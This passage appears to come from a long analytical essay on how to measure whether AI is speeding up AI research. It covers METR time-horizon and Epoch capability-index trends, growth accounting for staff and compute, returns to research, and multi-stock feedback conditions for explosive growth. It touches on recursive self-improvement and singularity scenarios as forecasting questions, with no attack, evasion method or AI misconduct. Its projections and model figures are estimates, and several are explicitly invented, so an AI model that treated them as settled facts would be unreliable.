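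AI systems could not have contributed much to the research behind this speed-up. In April 2024 the best models had time horizons of six or seven minutes by METR's original estimates, and Anthropic's staff were still pasting short pieces of code from a chatbot into their editors. Models may have helped prepare training data, but it is hard to see how that could have nearly doubled the pace of the whole field. The pace has therefore nearly doubled once without much help from AI, so a second doubling would not by itself show that AI caused it.

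The 2024 acceleration may also be partly an artefact of how progress is measured. *General capability and capabilities generally* points out that people design benchmarks in response to the models of the day, so the ECI and the time horizon could share a distortion. Both also rely heavily on code and mathematics, and the pace may have changed less in work that no program can check.

### METR's doubling times

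METR's estimate of the pace depends on where the series starts. The table gives the doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and the yearly growth they imply.

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The later windows show faster growth, but a one-off jump would produce the same pattern. Suppose the horizon always doubles every 196 days, except for a single fourfold jump in the last two years. A fit over seven years would give a doubling time of about 170 days, and a fit over the last two years about 128. The jump has more effect on the shorter fit because it is averaged with less steady growth. The shorter window also contains fewer models, so each one has more influence on the estimate.

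The measured pace also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR replaced its first task set with a larger one in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while its estimate since 2019 barely changed.

*METR Time Horizons*, an article written soon after that update, attributes the recent pace to developers rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which began as a small part of their computing budgets. They can't keep multiplying it so quickly once it takes up a large share, so the author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. If that is right, the 89-day figure describes a temporary phase.

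METR's readings for the strongest models of 2026 cannot settle this, because these models succeed at most of the long tasks. A model's horizon is the task length at which its fitted success curve crosses 50%, and for these models that point lies near or beyond the longest tasks. One or two successes or failures can then change the estimate a lot. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, already had an estimated horizon of 4.8 hours with an interval from 1.8 to 20 hours. Globaia notes that METR flags measurements above 16 hours as less reliable.

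METR's task set is of little use for measuring models at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The longest task in the set takes 30 hours, and outside estimates of the model's horizon are longer than that. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, inferred a horizon of around 40 hours from the model's other scores, while *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours.

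Some analysts leave out every model above 16 hours when they fit a trend, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does. This keeps unreliable figures out of the fit, but it also removes the models that would show whether the pace changed in 2026.

The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it stays within the range of task lengths for longer. Todd found that the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) was on trend or slightly below it, although its 50% horizon was slightly above. A real acceleration should eventually appear in both.

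### How one late model can remove a break

Seven of Epoch AI's record scores show how much can depend on the last point in a series.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 April 2025 | 144.0 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 146.8 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 148.8 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 154.0 |

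At the start of November 2025, before Gemini 3 Pro was released, progress seemed to have slowed by almost two thirds since June. The best score had risen by 6.5 points in the 175 days from o1 to o3-pro, or 13.5 points a year. It then rose by 1.6 points in the 119 days from o3-pro to GPT-5 Pro, or 4.8 points a year.

When Google releases Gemini 3 Pro, the rise since o3-pro becomes 5.2 points in 161 days, or 11.9 a year, and most of the slowdown disappears. The result is similar if we fit a line through all the data points instead of just the first and last, and including Gemini 3 Pro then raises the pace after June from 4.8 to 10.4 points a year.

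This still leaves out the uncertainty in the new score. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. At the bottom of that range, the pace since June would be about 6 points a year, less than half the earlier pace. At the top, it would be about 22 points a year, 1.6 times the earlier pace. This one model's score is therefore compatible with a slowdown, no change or an acceleration. The analyst also chose June as the dividing line only after seeing the scores.

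A slow period also makes a misleading baseline. Measured against 4.8 points a year, a return to 13.5 would count as a 2.8-fold speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR has acknowledged a similar risk in its work on Anthropic, where growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low.

Mythos raised the same problem in the other direction. Todd calculated that it represented about six months of progress in two months on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. It appeared to be on trend on Epoch AI's scale, but that estimate was converted from Anthropic's scores, so the two results are not independent. Todd thought a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute was more likely than a feedback loop, which was a reasonable judgement with only one model to go on. More models above the old trend would have been evidence against a fluke,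 but not against a continuing increase in compute.

### Release dates and unreleased models

Most charts place a model at its release date, but the research that produced it ended earlier. Suppose a company finishes a model every six months, each one 5 points better than the last, and tests each for six months before releasing it. If it cuts the testing of one model to three months, that model comes out three months after its predecessor. The pace appears to double, although research has not sped up. A company that holds models back for longer will seem to slow down.

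Todd's figure for Mythos, "six months in two", becomes six months in three if the measured period ends at an assumed full release a month later. This lowers the apparent speed-up from 3 times to 2 times.

The date a model finished training is a better guide to the pace of research, but outsiders rarely know it. They also cannot see models a company keeps to itself. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's assessment covered three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026.

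With public models alone, one could read Anthropic's record as a single step up at Mythos, with the same pace before and after. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. Including them puts several points above the old trend instead of one, which is stronger evidence that the pace changed, and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

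Adding unreleased models can also introduce a bias if analysts do it only for recent months. If they date older models by release and the newest by the end of training, the last gap in the series omits the months the company spent on testing, so progress across that gap looks too fast. A fair comparison must use the same kind of date for every model and include unreleased models from earlier years. METR identified one from 2022, but only Anthropic knows how many others it did not release.

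## Accounting for growth in staff, compute, capital and data

Even an accurately measured pace of AI progress includes the effect of outside inputs the developer bought, such as staff and compute, so the next step is to subtract what growth in those inputs contributed. Economists do this for countries by subtracting what additional workers and machines can explain from the growth in output. They call the rest the Solow residual, after the economist Robert Solow.

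Growth accounting for an AI company takes two steps. The first subtracts the growth of training compute from the growth of capability, which leaves the improvement in algorithms. The second subtracts the growth of research effort from that improvement. The remainder includes AI's contribution, but other factors may also be part of it.

### Separating training compute from better algorithms

Researchers multiply training compute, T, by algorithmic efficiency, A, to get "effective compute". Growth accounting uses logarithms because they turn this product into a sum, so the growth from each factor can be added.

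If g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, then

g of effective compute = g_T + g_A

Suppose a developer uses 4.5 times as much training compute as last year, with algorithms three times as efficient. Then g_T is 1.50 and g_A is 1.10, so training compute accounts for 58% of the growth and algorithms for 42%. If the algorithms had become ten times as efficient, g_A would be 2.30 and their share would be 60%.

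A company can calculate its training compute from the number of chips it used and how long they ran. Researchers can't measure efficiency directly, so they infer it from the capability that compute doesn't explain. If they underestimate a model's training compute by half, they overestimate its efficiency by a factor of two.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate. The researchers fitted an equation to data from about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In the equation, prediction errors fall as models get larger and train on more text. It also allows the same model size and amount of text to give lower errors each year. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, an almost threefold gain per year.

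If this trend held from 2014 to 2023, algorithmic progress was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the two effects are hard to separate because compute and algorithms improved together. The cleanest check would be to train a model with old algorithms and today's compute, but this is expensive and has little commercial use.

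### Adding up research effort

Cunningham and colleagues combine staff (L), experimental compute (E) and research inference compute (K) into a single quantity, research effort (R). Its growth is the average growth of the three inputs, weighted by their shares, S, of research spending:

g_R = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K

The reason for using spending as the weight is that a company has an incentive to spend well. If another million dollars would bring more research when spent on chips than on salaries, the company should move money from salaries to chips. It should stop when the last million brings the same amount of research everywhere. At that point, each input's price is proportional to what one more unit of it adds:

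p = μ × (extra research from one more unit)

where μ is the same for every input. Multiplying both sides by the quantity of the input gives the company's spending on it. If doubling every input doubles R, an input's share of total spending then equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. When experiments take half the budget, for example, 1% more experimental compute raises research effort by 0.5%.

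The condition that doubling every input doubles R is less restrictive than it sounds, because R has no natural unit. Doubling effort may still produce less than twice as much progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for this with a separate exponent, λ, as the Jones model does.

The table works through an example with invented numbers.

| Input | Share of spending | Growth in a year | Contribution to g_R |
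|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1/3 | 2.5 times | 0.31 |
| Experimental compute | 1/2 | 3.3 times | 0.60 |
| Research inference compute | 1/6 | 10 times | 0.38 |
| Research effort | 1 | 3.6 times | 1.29 |

Averaging the growth factors directly, without logarithms, would give 4.15, which is too high.

An analyst with no data on research inference might leave it out and rescale the other shares to 40% and 60%. Research effort would then seem to grow by a factor of 2.95. Research inference is a sixth of the budget here, but it accounts for 30% of the growth in effort.

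### When spending shares mislead

The cost-share rule assumes a company has had time to adjust its spending, which fits AI companies in 2026 poorly. Developers order chips long in advance and can't always get as many as they want. If a company would buy more chips at the current price but can't get them, its last chip is worth more than it cost, so the spending share understates what chips add. The spending share overstates what new employees add if they need months to become productive.

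Cunningham and colleagues reply that spending still shows what a company believes each input adds. This defence is reasonable for salaries, because companies have long experience with them. It is weaker for research agents, because a company that began using them seriously a few months ago may have little idea what they are worth.

The shares can also change quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started below 1%. If research inference rises from 0.1% of a fixed research budget to 10% at constant prices, its quantity grows 100-fold. Weighting that growth by the initial share gives a 0.5% increase in research effort, while weighting it by the final share gives 58%. Averaging the two shares is a common compromise and gives 26%, but there is no particular reason to think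 it is right when the change is this large.

Pay is also hard to measure, because AI companies give employees shares as well as salaries. When a company's valuation doubles, its existing share grants double in value, although the employees do the same work. An analyst who counts the grants at their new value will give staff too much weight. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used salaries and assumed that they make up 40% of total pay. The assumption causes no problem if the true proportion is constant, but it probably isn't constant at companies whose valuations have risen so fast.

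### Capital and falling chip prices

Capital doesn't appear in the formula because the chips and staff it buys are already included, and money a company hasn't yet spent adds no research.

Chips last for several years, so the relevant cost is the value of a year's use rather than the purchase price. Whitfill and Wu estimate this from cloud rental prices, since owning a chip should cost about as much as renting one in a competitive market. They note, however, that the market isn't competitive, because Nvidia supplies so much of it.

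Total spending can still be useful when nobody knows the quantities of the separate inputs. Growth in spending is partly growth in prices, and subtracting that part leaves the growth in effort:

g_R = g_spending − g_prices

Here g_prices is the average growth of input prices, weighted by spending shares. Suppose research spending triples, with half of it going to staff and half to compute. Wages rise by 10%, and the price of computation falls by 30%. In logs, the weighted price growth is 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.36 = −0.13, so research effort grows by 1.10 + 0.13 = 1.23, or a factor of 3.4.

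Economists who study research often divide spending by researchers' wages instead. In this example, this method would give a factor of 2.7, because it treats computation as if it had become more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues say that no existing price index suits AI research, and they want companies to build their own.

Large buyers can also push up the prices they pay. *Estimating Idea Production* warns that doubling spending may therefore buy less than twice the research, and that the next researcher a company hires may be less productive than its average one. Dividing spending by average wages doesn't correct for this lower productivity or for the wrong mix of inputs.

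### What outsiders know about the inputs

The best public figures describe different companies and years, and several cover more than research.

| Input | Public estimate | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2 to 3 times a year, 2023–2025 | Includes employees outside research |
| AI chips | 3.3 times a year | Covers the world's stock, not one company's |
| Training compute | 4 to 5 times a year since 2010 | Few data after 2024 |
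| Experimental compute | 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 | A share of compute, not of spending |
| Research inference compute | 100-fold rise in its share at OpenAI in six months, coding only | No amounts or spending |
| Data | Billions of dollars at OpenAI and Anthropic | No reliable growth rate |

Headcount is the easiest figure to find, but it includes salespeople and lawyers. Whitfill and Wu used headcounts from the data company PitchBook, which doesn't separate research staff from other employees, and assumed that researchers stayed a constant share of the total. If a company hires mostly salespeople as its revenue grows, this assumption overstates the growth of its research staff.

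Training compute may now be growing more slowly than its long-term trend. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) put the trend at a factor of 4.5 a year but projected about 3.5 a year from then on. One reason was that, apart from xAI's Grok 3, few models still in use had been trained with much more compute than GPT-4.

Estimates of the share of compute that goes to experiments conflict. Epoch AI estimated that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and its researchers found similar ratios at Chinese companies. But the news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent three dollars on training for every dollar on research compute that year, which would put research at 25% of the total. The two may classify runs differently. Epoch AI counts a run as an experiment if its results never went directly into a public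 product, while others might call a large trial run "training".

This disagreement has little effect on the estimated growth in research effort, because staff and experimental compute grow at similar rates. Suppose a company spends $100 million on compute for training and experiments, and $50 million on research staff. If experiments take 90% of the compute, staff make up 36% of research spending. If experiments take 25%, staff make up 67%. With staff growing 2.5-fold and experimental compute 3.3-fold, research effort grows by a factor of about 3.0 in the first case and 2.7 in the second. Research inference grows much faster, so its weight matters a lot, but no company has published that weight.

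Almost as little is known about spending on data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, puts yearly revenue at around $1 billion each for Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data. Most of that revenue seems to come from large AI developers. Millidge thinks data spending may be growing about as fast as compute spending, but says he lacks the figures to show it.

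METR had access to much better data for its work on Anthropic, but outsiders can't redo the accounting. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company "redacted a lot" from the published report because the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

### How fast algorithms improve

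The 2024 estimate of a threefold gain a year is still widely used, and two other figures seemed to support it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists it (a halving time of 8 months) alongside a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (6 months), and an estimate of about threefold based on the prices of open models (7.5 months).

The estimates agree less closely once they include newer models and later stages of training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) collects central estimates ranging from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. Its own best guess, which covers all of training, including the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, is about 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 50-fold.

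The older figure of 3 covers only pretraining, in models up to 2023, while the newer figure of 10 covers more of the process, so the increase doesn't mean that progress has tripled. Epoch AI thinks progress may also have sped up recently, but we can't tell from these two numbers.

Other estimates differ because they measure something else. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only about 1.6 times a year when training data and model size stay the same, which excludes much of what a developer would count as an improvement. At the other extreme, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* measures how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing capability.

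Catching up is easier partly because a new model can learn from an older one's answers, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a model called BERT and took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it doesn't by itself show how to build a more capable model than any that exists.

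A tenfold yearly gain also looks suspiciously large. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so that rate would imply a roughly millionfold gain in efficiency. Epoch AI points out that the two models' designs differ too little to make this plausible. Better data could explain much of the gain, as Millidge argues, and some methods may save more compute in larger training runs.

A direct comparison of two models gives a lower estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Epoch AI calculates a gain of two to five times a year from this comparison. One test can't represent everything a model does, so "several times a year" seems a safer conclusion than any exact figure.

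### The return to research

The return to research says how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises. It is the ratio of the two growth rates:

return to research = g_A / g_R

A return of 1 means that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. In the Jones model, the return equals λ / (1 − φ), so a low return can come from duplicated work, from ideas that get harder to find, or from both.

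The ratio follows from how the growth rate of efficiency changes over time. More effort raises it at a rate of λ × g_R. The growing stock of past discoveries lowers it at a rate of (1 − φ) × g_A if φ is below 1. When efficiency grows steadily, the two effects must cancel out, so

λ × g_R = (1 − φ) × g_A

and rearranging gives g_A / g_R = λ / (1 − φ).

In the example with invented shares, research effort grew by a factor of 3.6. If efficiency tripled over the same year, the return is 1.10 / 1.29, or about 0.85. Omitting research inference lowers the measured growth in effort to a factor of 2.95 and raises the estimated return to about 1.0. Leaving out a fast-growing input therefore makes research look more productive than it was.

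The uncertainty about efficiency has a much larger effect. Epoch AI's range for efficiency gains runs from 2 to 50 times a year, which gives returns from 0.54 to 3.0 if research effort still grows by a factor of 3.6. A tenfold gain gives 1.8. The tenfold figure includes gains from better data, so the calculation should also count the effort that went into the data. Counting only the growth of staff and compute wrongly attributes the gains from data to them.

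Simple division also fails when the growth of effort suddenly changes. Suppose λ is 1 and φ is 0, so that the true return is 1, and effort and efficiency have both been tripling every year. Effort then starts to grow tenfold a year. Efficiency rises by a factor of only 5.3 in the first year, because its growth takes time to catch up, so division gives a return of 0.72 instead of 1. A company that has just expanded its use of research agents is in roughly this position, and its recent figures could make the return look too low.

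The choice of period also matters because algorithms may improve in jumps. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations. They attribute 72% of the gain they measured, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The measured return will be high for a period that includes such a jump and low for the quiet years after it.

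It is also unclear whose effort to count. *Estimating Idea Production* discusses this for chess programs, where one could count only the people who work on the leading program or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow group grows faster because it starts from a smaller base, so counting only that group gives a lower estimate of the return to research effort. For Anthropic, the narrow count would include only its own researchers. But Anthropic also benefits from discoveries published elsewhere, and research across the field has probably grown more slowly than Anthropic's staff.

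*Estimating Idea Production* finds that, in many cases, no measure of effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Research surely does have an effect, but the data are often too poor to show it. Returns of 0.85 and 1 are therefore rough working values, and the difference between them is well within the error.

### What the remainder contains

To look for AI's contribution, an analyst can measure the return on research effort from a period before AI helped much, then use it to calculate how much progress later inputs should have produced. Suppose that in the earlier period, growth in staff and experimental compute multiplied research effort by 2.95 each year, and efficiency tripled each year. In a later year, the inputs grow at the same rate, but efficiency rises by a factor of 4.5. Input growth accounts for a factor of 3, leaving a factor of 1.5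 unexplained.

Growth in staff, compute, capital or data can explain faster progress only if that growth has itself sped up. If a company's chip stock has always grown 3.3-fold a year, that growth can't explain a recent acceleration. According to The Indian Express, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Staff or experimental compute could still have grown faster than before.

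AI could be responsible for all, part or none of the remainder of 1.5. Some of the remainder may come from running more AI systems. If the company used more of its compute for research agents, that growth belongs with the outside inputs, although how to treat chips bought with AI revenue is a later question. But if a new model does twice as much research on the same chips, research inference compute stays the same, and the remainder includes the gain that the core feedback loop depends on.

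A lucky discovery can produce a remainder of the same size. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of seven, equivalent to almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. More recently, reasoning models also raised the measured pace. If a company happens to find such a method, its remainder jumps, and nobody can tell from the remainder alone whether a person or an AI had the idea.

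Talent has a similar effect, because a headcount treats all researchers alike. A company might hire ten outstanding people from a competitor and improve its algorithms much faster, even though its staff grows by less than 1%. Their higher pay would slightly raise staff's share of spending, but this would understate their contribution if they are worth far more than they are paid.

Developers can also become more efficient without matching effort by copying ideas. They can read a competitor's paper, hire someone who knows its methods or train on its model's answers. If several companies benefit from each other's AI-assisted discoveries, the progress left over after accounting for one company's inputs may partly reflect the work of another company's AI.

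Measurement error may be the largest part of the remainder. In the example, if the analyst's figure for the later model's training compute is a third too low, the model's true efficiency gain is 3, not 4.5, and the remainder disappears. Economists have the same difficulty even with data they have studied for decades. *Estimating Idea Production* compares two estimates of China's annual productivity growth after 1978, one of 3.6% and one close to zero. They differ largely because they use different figures for the country's output.

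Errors can also make AI's contribution look too small. If most of the company's new employees went into sales, its research effort grew by less than a factor of 2.95, and the inputs explain less than a factor of 3. AI may have contributed a factor of more than 1.5, so the remainder is not an upper limit on AI's contribution.

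## Deciding whether inputs that AI pays for count as outside inputs

Suppose a company sells access to its AI and spends the revenue on chips for experiments. Growth accounting treats those chips as an outside input and subtracts what they contributed to progress. But the company could not have bought them without the revenue from its AI, so the subtraction removes part of what AI caused. Staff and data bought with the same revenue raise the same problem.

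Subtracting none of the inputs that AI pays for is no better. Companies in every industry sell products and reinvest the money to make better ones, so an analyst who subtracted nothing could conclude that an AI was improving itself when it did no research and its developer's business was simply growing.

### Direct and total effects

A more capable AI can speed up research in two ways:

- more capable AI → more research → better algorithms
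- more capable AI → more revenue → more chips → more research → better algorithms

The direct effect is the change a more capable AI brings while staff, compute, capital and data stay the same. The total effect also includes the changes the AI brings by changing those inputs.

Suppose a new model raises a company's research output by 10% with the same staff and chips. The company then uses extra revenue from the model to buy 20% more chips. If 1% more chips raises research output by about 0.5%, the purchase raises it by another 9.5%. The model's direct effect is 10%, and its total effect, including the extra chips, is about 20%.

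Statisticians call the chips in this example a mediator, because they lie on the path from the cause to the effect. Controlling for a mediator removes the part of the effect that passes through it. But a company also buys chips for reasons unrelated to its AI. If interest rates fall and the company borrows to buy another 20%, research output will be 32% higher than at the start. An analyst who doesn't control for chips would attribute the whole 32% to AI.

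The analyst therefore has to separate the new chips the company bought because its AI improved from those it would have bought anyway. The company's accounts won't show this, because it can pay for chips with investors' money and salaries with revenue, or the reverse.

The word "total" can also mislead. The total elasticity E, for example, holds compute fixed, so it leaves out every effect that passes through revenue. Anyone who reports a total effect should list the inputs they allowed to change.

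### Better AI workers and more of them

A company can get more AI labour by improving its model or by running more copies of it. Cunningham and colleagues write the amount of AI labour, N, as

N = K × C^γ

where K is research inference compute, C is capability and γ says how much quality is worth compared with quantity. Doubling K doubles N. They measure C on a scale where each ECI point multiplies it by about 2.7, and older estimates then put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. At those values, one more point is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies. The range is rough, since it combines two studies that used different tasks and models. The formula also breaks down for large differences in quality, because no number of GPT-2 copies could do the work of a research engineer.

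A strict test of self-improvement holds K fixed and lets C rise. It should fix compute rather than the number of model copies, because better algorithms can reduce the compute each copy needs, letting the company run more copies on the same chips.

AI can also improve while the amount of AI labour a company gets from its chips falls. Suppose each copy of a new model does 1.5 times as much work as a copy of the old one but needs twice the compute. Chips that ran 10,000 old copies can run 5,000 new ones, which do as much work as 7,500 old copies. The company gets a quarter less AI labour from its chips unless the new model can do work that the old one couldn't.

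Companies can also move chips from experiments to research agents without buying more, as OpenAI did when it raised the share of its research compute that went to coding agents. A test that holds total compute constant would count the benefit of this move as AI's contribution, but a test that holds the compute for each use constant would not. Holding the total constant seems more sensible, since OpenAI made the move because its agents had become more useful.

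Data needs a similar distinction. When a model writes training tasks or builds practice environments on existing chips, it uses no new outside input, so the benefit is part of the direct effect. Data that the company buys with AI revenue should be counted the same way as the chips it buys, and so should records of how customers use the product, which grow with sales. Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering of pretraining text brings a one-time gain, but companies may be able to keep expanding and automating the production of data for later training.

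### When several stocks feed one another

The condition E > 1 is based on one stock, or quantity that builds up over time: algorithmic efficiency. If AI also pays for compute, there are at least two stocks, and each affects how fast the other grows.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, working paper, April 2026) presents a general model of this. As in the Jones model, ideas get harder to find. But research and automation in one sector can make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to research.

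Cunningham and colleagues apply the model to AI with five stocks: algorithmic efficiency, data, training compute, experiment compute, and compute for research inference. They put the elasticities into a matrix, which shows how much faster each stock builds up when another is 1% larger. AI progress accelerates by itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is greater than 1.

An eigenvalue is easiest to understand with two stocks. This example uses efficiency and training compute, with invented numbers.

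| | With 1% more efficiency | With 1% more training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in efficiency rises by | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Yearly addition to compute rises by | 0.55% | 0.55% |

The 0.8 is E from the earlier example, where φ was 0.5 and the core loop was 0.3. More training compute also makes the AI more capable and therefore better at research, which gives the other 0.3. For the bottom row, suppose 1% more of either stock makes the AI 2% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability raises spending on chips by 0.275%.

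If both stocks are 1% larger, the yearly gain in efficiency rises by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1%, and the yearly addition to compute rises by 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.1%. The dominant eigenvalue is 1.1, the ratio of each addition's percentage rise to its stock's. In most matrices, the stocks have to rise by different percentages for this ratio to be the same for every stock. In either case, an eigenvalue above 1 means the additions rise proportionally more than the stocks, so growth speeds up.

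With compute fixed, only the 0.8 remains and progress slows down. With efficiency fixed, only the 0.55 from compute to itself remains, and growth in compute slows down too. The two loops can sustain an acceleration only together. If both stocks first double in 12 months, each later doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before.

The result depends heavily on how much capability raises spending. If 1% more capability raised spending on chips by 0.15% instead of 0.275%, the eigenvalue would be 0.94. The threshold is a 0.2% rise in spending.

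Cunningham and colleagues also express the condition as three channels whose sum must exceed 1:

- the core loop's strength divided by 1 − φ
- the loop from capability through revenue to training compute and data, and back to capability
- the loop from capability through revenue to experimental and research inference compute, which then improves algorithms

In the example, the first channel is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and the second is 0.55. The third is zero because the example leaves out compute for research. The sum, 1.15, differs from the eigenvalue, but both cross 1 at the same point. This version of the condition assumes that spending on each input rises in proportion to revenue, and that neither φ nor the second channel is large enough to cause acceleration on its own.

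The second channel doesn't require AI to do any research. A company could sell a chatbot, buy chips with the revenue and train a better chatbot with human researchers. If this channel alone exceeded 1, AI capability would accelerate even if AI played no part in designing its successor. An eigenvalue above 1 is therefore evidence that the business and its technology together sustain their own growth, which is a weaker claim than that AI improves itself.

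Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. Full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks didn't change this outcome if tasks were automated fast enough. The simulation shows that modest automation elsewhere can matter a great deal once software research is fully automated. But no company has reached that point, so the six years can't be counted from today.

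The economic loops are probably also slower than the core loop, as Cunningham and colleagues note. A company can use a better algorithm in its next training run, but it may have to wait for a new data centre before it can use more chips.

### What revenue and capital spending show

AI companies' revenue has grown fast enough to make the economic loop plausible. Sherwood News, in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Later figures are less certain because Axios, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), and Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), relied on unnamed sources.

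Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, 77% more than the year before. This figure is a poor measure of how much spending AI revenue pays for, because it covers much more than chips for AI research, and because Alphabet and Meta can finance their spending from advertising businesses that were large before today's AI models existed.

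These figures don't give the elasticity needed for the model, which is how much more a company can spend when its AI becomes 1% more capable. Revenue can also grow because a company hires more salespeople or because customers slowly learn to use a product that hasn't changed. Much of the revenue goes to running the AI for customers, which leaves less for research.

Customers also keep much of the value, and the developer can buy chips only with the part it receives. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI chatbots are worth substantially more to consumers than the companies earn from them. The evidence of a strong loop is weaker still for the economy as a whole. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

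The loop may be weaker for the industry than for a single company. When Anthropic wins a customer from OpenAI, Anthropic can buy more chips but OpenAI can buy fewer. A single company can also expand without raising chip prices much, but if all developers expand together, prices may rise. An eigenvalue estimated from one successful company would therefore overstate the feedback for AI as a whole.

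### How investors weaken the link

According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies' budgets come largely from outside investment, so their spending depends more on expected than on current revenue. Investors may provide money for chips before a more capable model exists, or refuse it after one appears because they expect competitors to catch up. Interest rates and general enthusiasm for AI also affect how much they invest. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore have very different budgets.

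Expectations also make it hard to tell cause from effect by timing. Suppose investors expect a breakthrough next year and finance a large data centre now, and its chips help produce the breakthrough. An analyst who looked only for spending that followed a gain in capability would miss this investment. But crediting it to AI would treat a belief about future AI as something existing AI had done.

This doesn't always weaken the loop. A small improvement in AI that convinces investors of much larger future profits could raise a company's budget far more than it raises revenue. But investors' response may be large one year and small the next, so an elasticity estimated during a boom could be badly wrong afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues want credible estimates of how the cost of raising money changes when a company's AI improves. Those would help, but they are hard to get because investors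 often learn about a new model and the company's other prospects at the same time.

### Reporting three answers

Analysts can't answer every question with a single way of controlling for inputs, so they should report three results side by side. The table uses the earlier example of the company that bought chips with both AI revenue and borrowed money.

| Treatment of inputs | Gain in research output | Question it answers |
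|---|---|---|
| All outside inputs fixed | 10% | How much does better AI add by itself? |
| Inputs financed by AI can respond | about 20% | How much does better AI add once its earnings are reinvested? |
| No controls | 32% | How much has research output grown for any reason? |

The first result shows whether acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that it doesn't depend on growth in outside inputs. The second is more useful for forecasting, since companies will probably keep reinvesting what their AI earns. If progress accelerates only in the second result, a shortage of chips or a loss of customers could end the acceleration. If it accelerates in the first, the acceleration could continue despite either problem, as long as the company kept the inputs it already had.

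The second result should be a range because nobody knows exactly how much investment AI progress caused. A low estimate would include only purchases the company could not have made without the extra revenue from its improved AI. A high estimate would add investment it probably could not have raised without that improvement.

The Indian Express quotes METR's conclusion that most of Anthropic's acceleration by October 2026 "is due to AI". Readers can't compare that statement with the condition E > 1 unless they know whether "AI" includes the chips and staff that Claude's revenue paid for.

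## Measuring how much AI contributes to AI research

Growth accounting infers AI's contribution only by subtracting the contributions of other factors. Researchers can also study it directly. One way is to compare how much people get done with and without AI, and the ratio of the two is called the uplift. Another is to give AI systems research to do alone.

An uplift of 4 can mean several different things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a 2026 essay, separates three of them:

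- AI is as useful to the company as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.
- AI is as useful as having four times as many equally skilled people.
- The work that people did last week would have taken them four times as long without AI.

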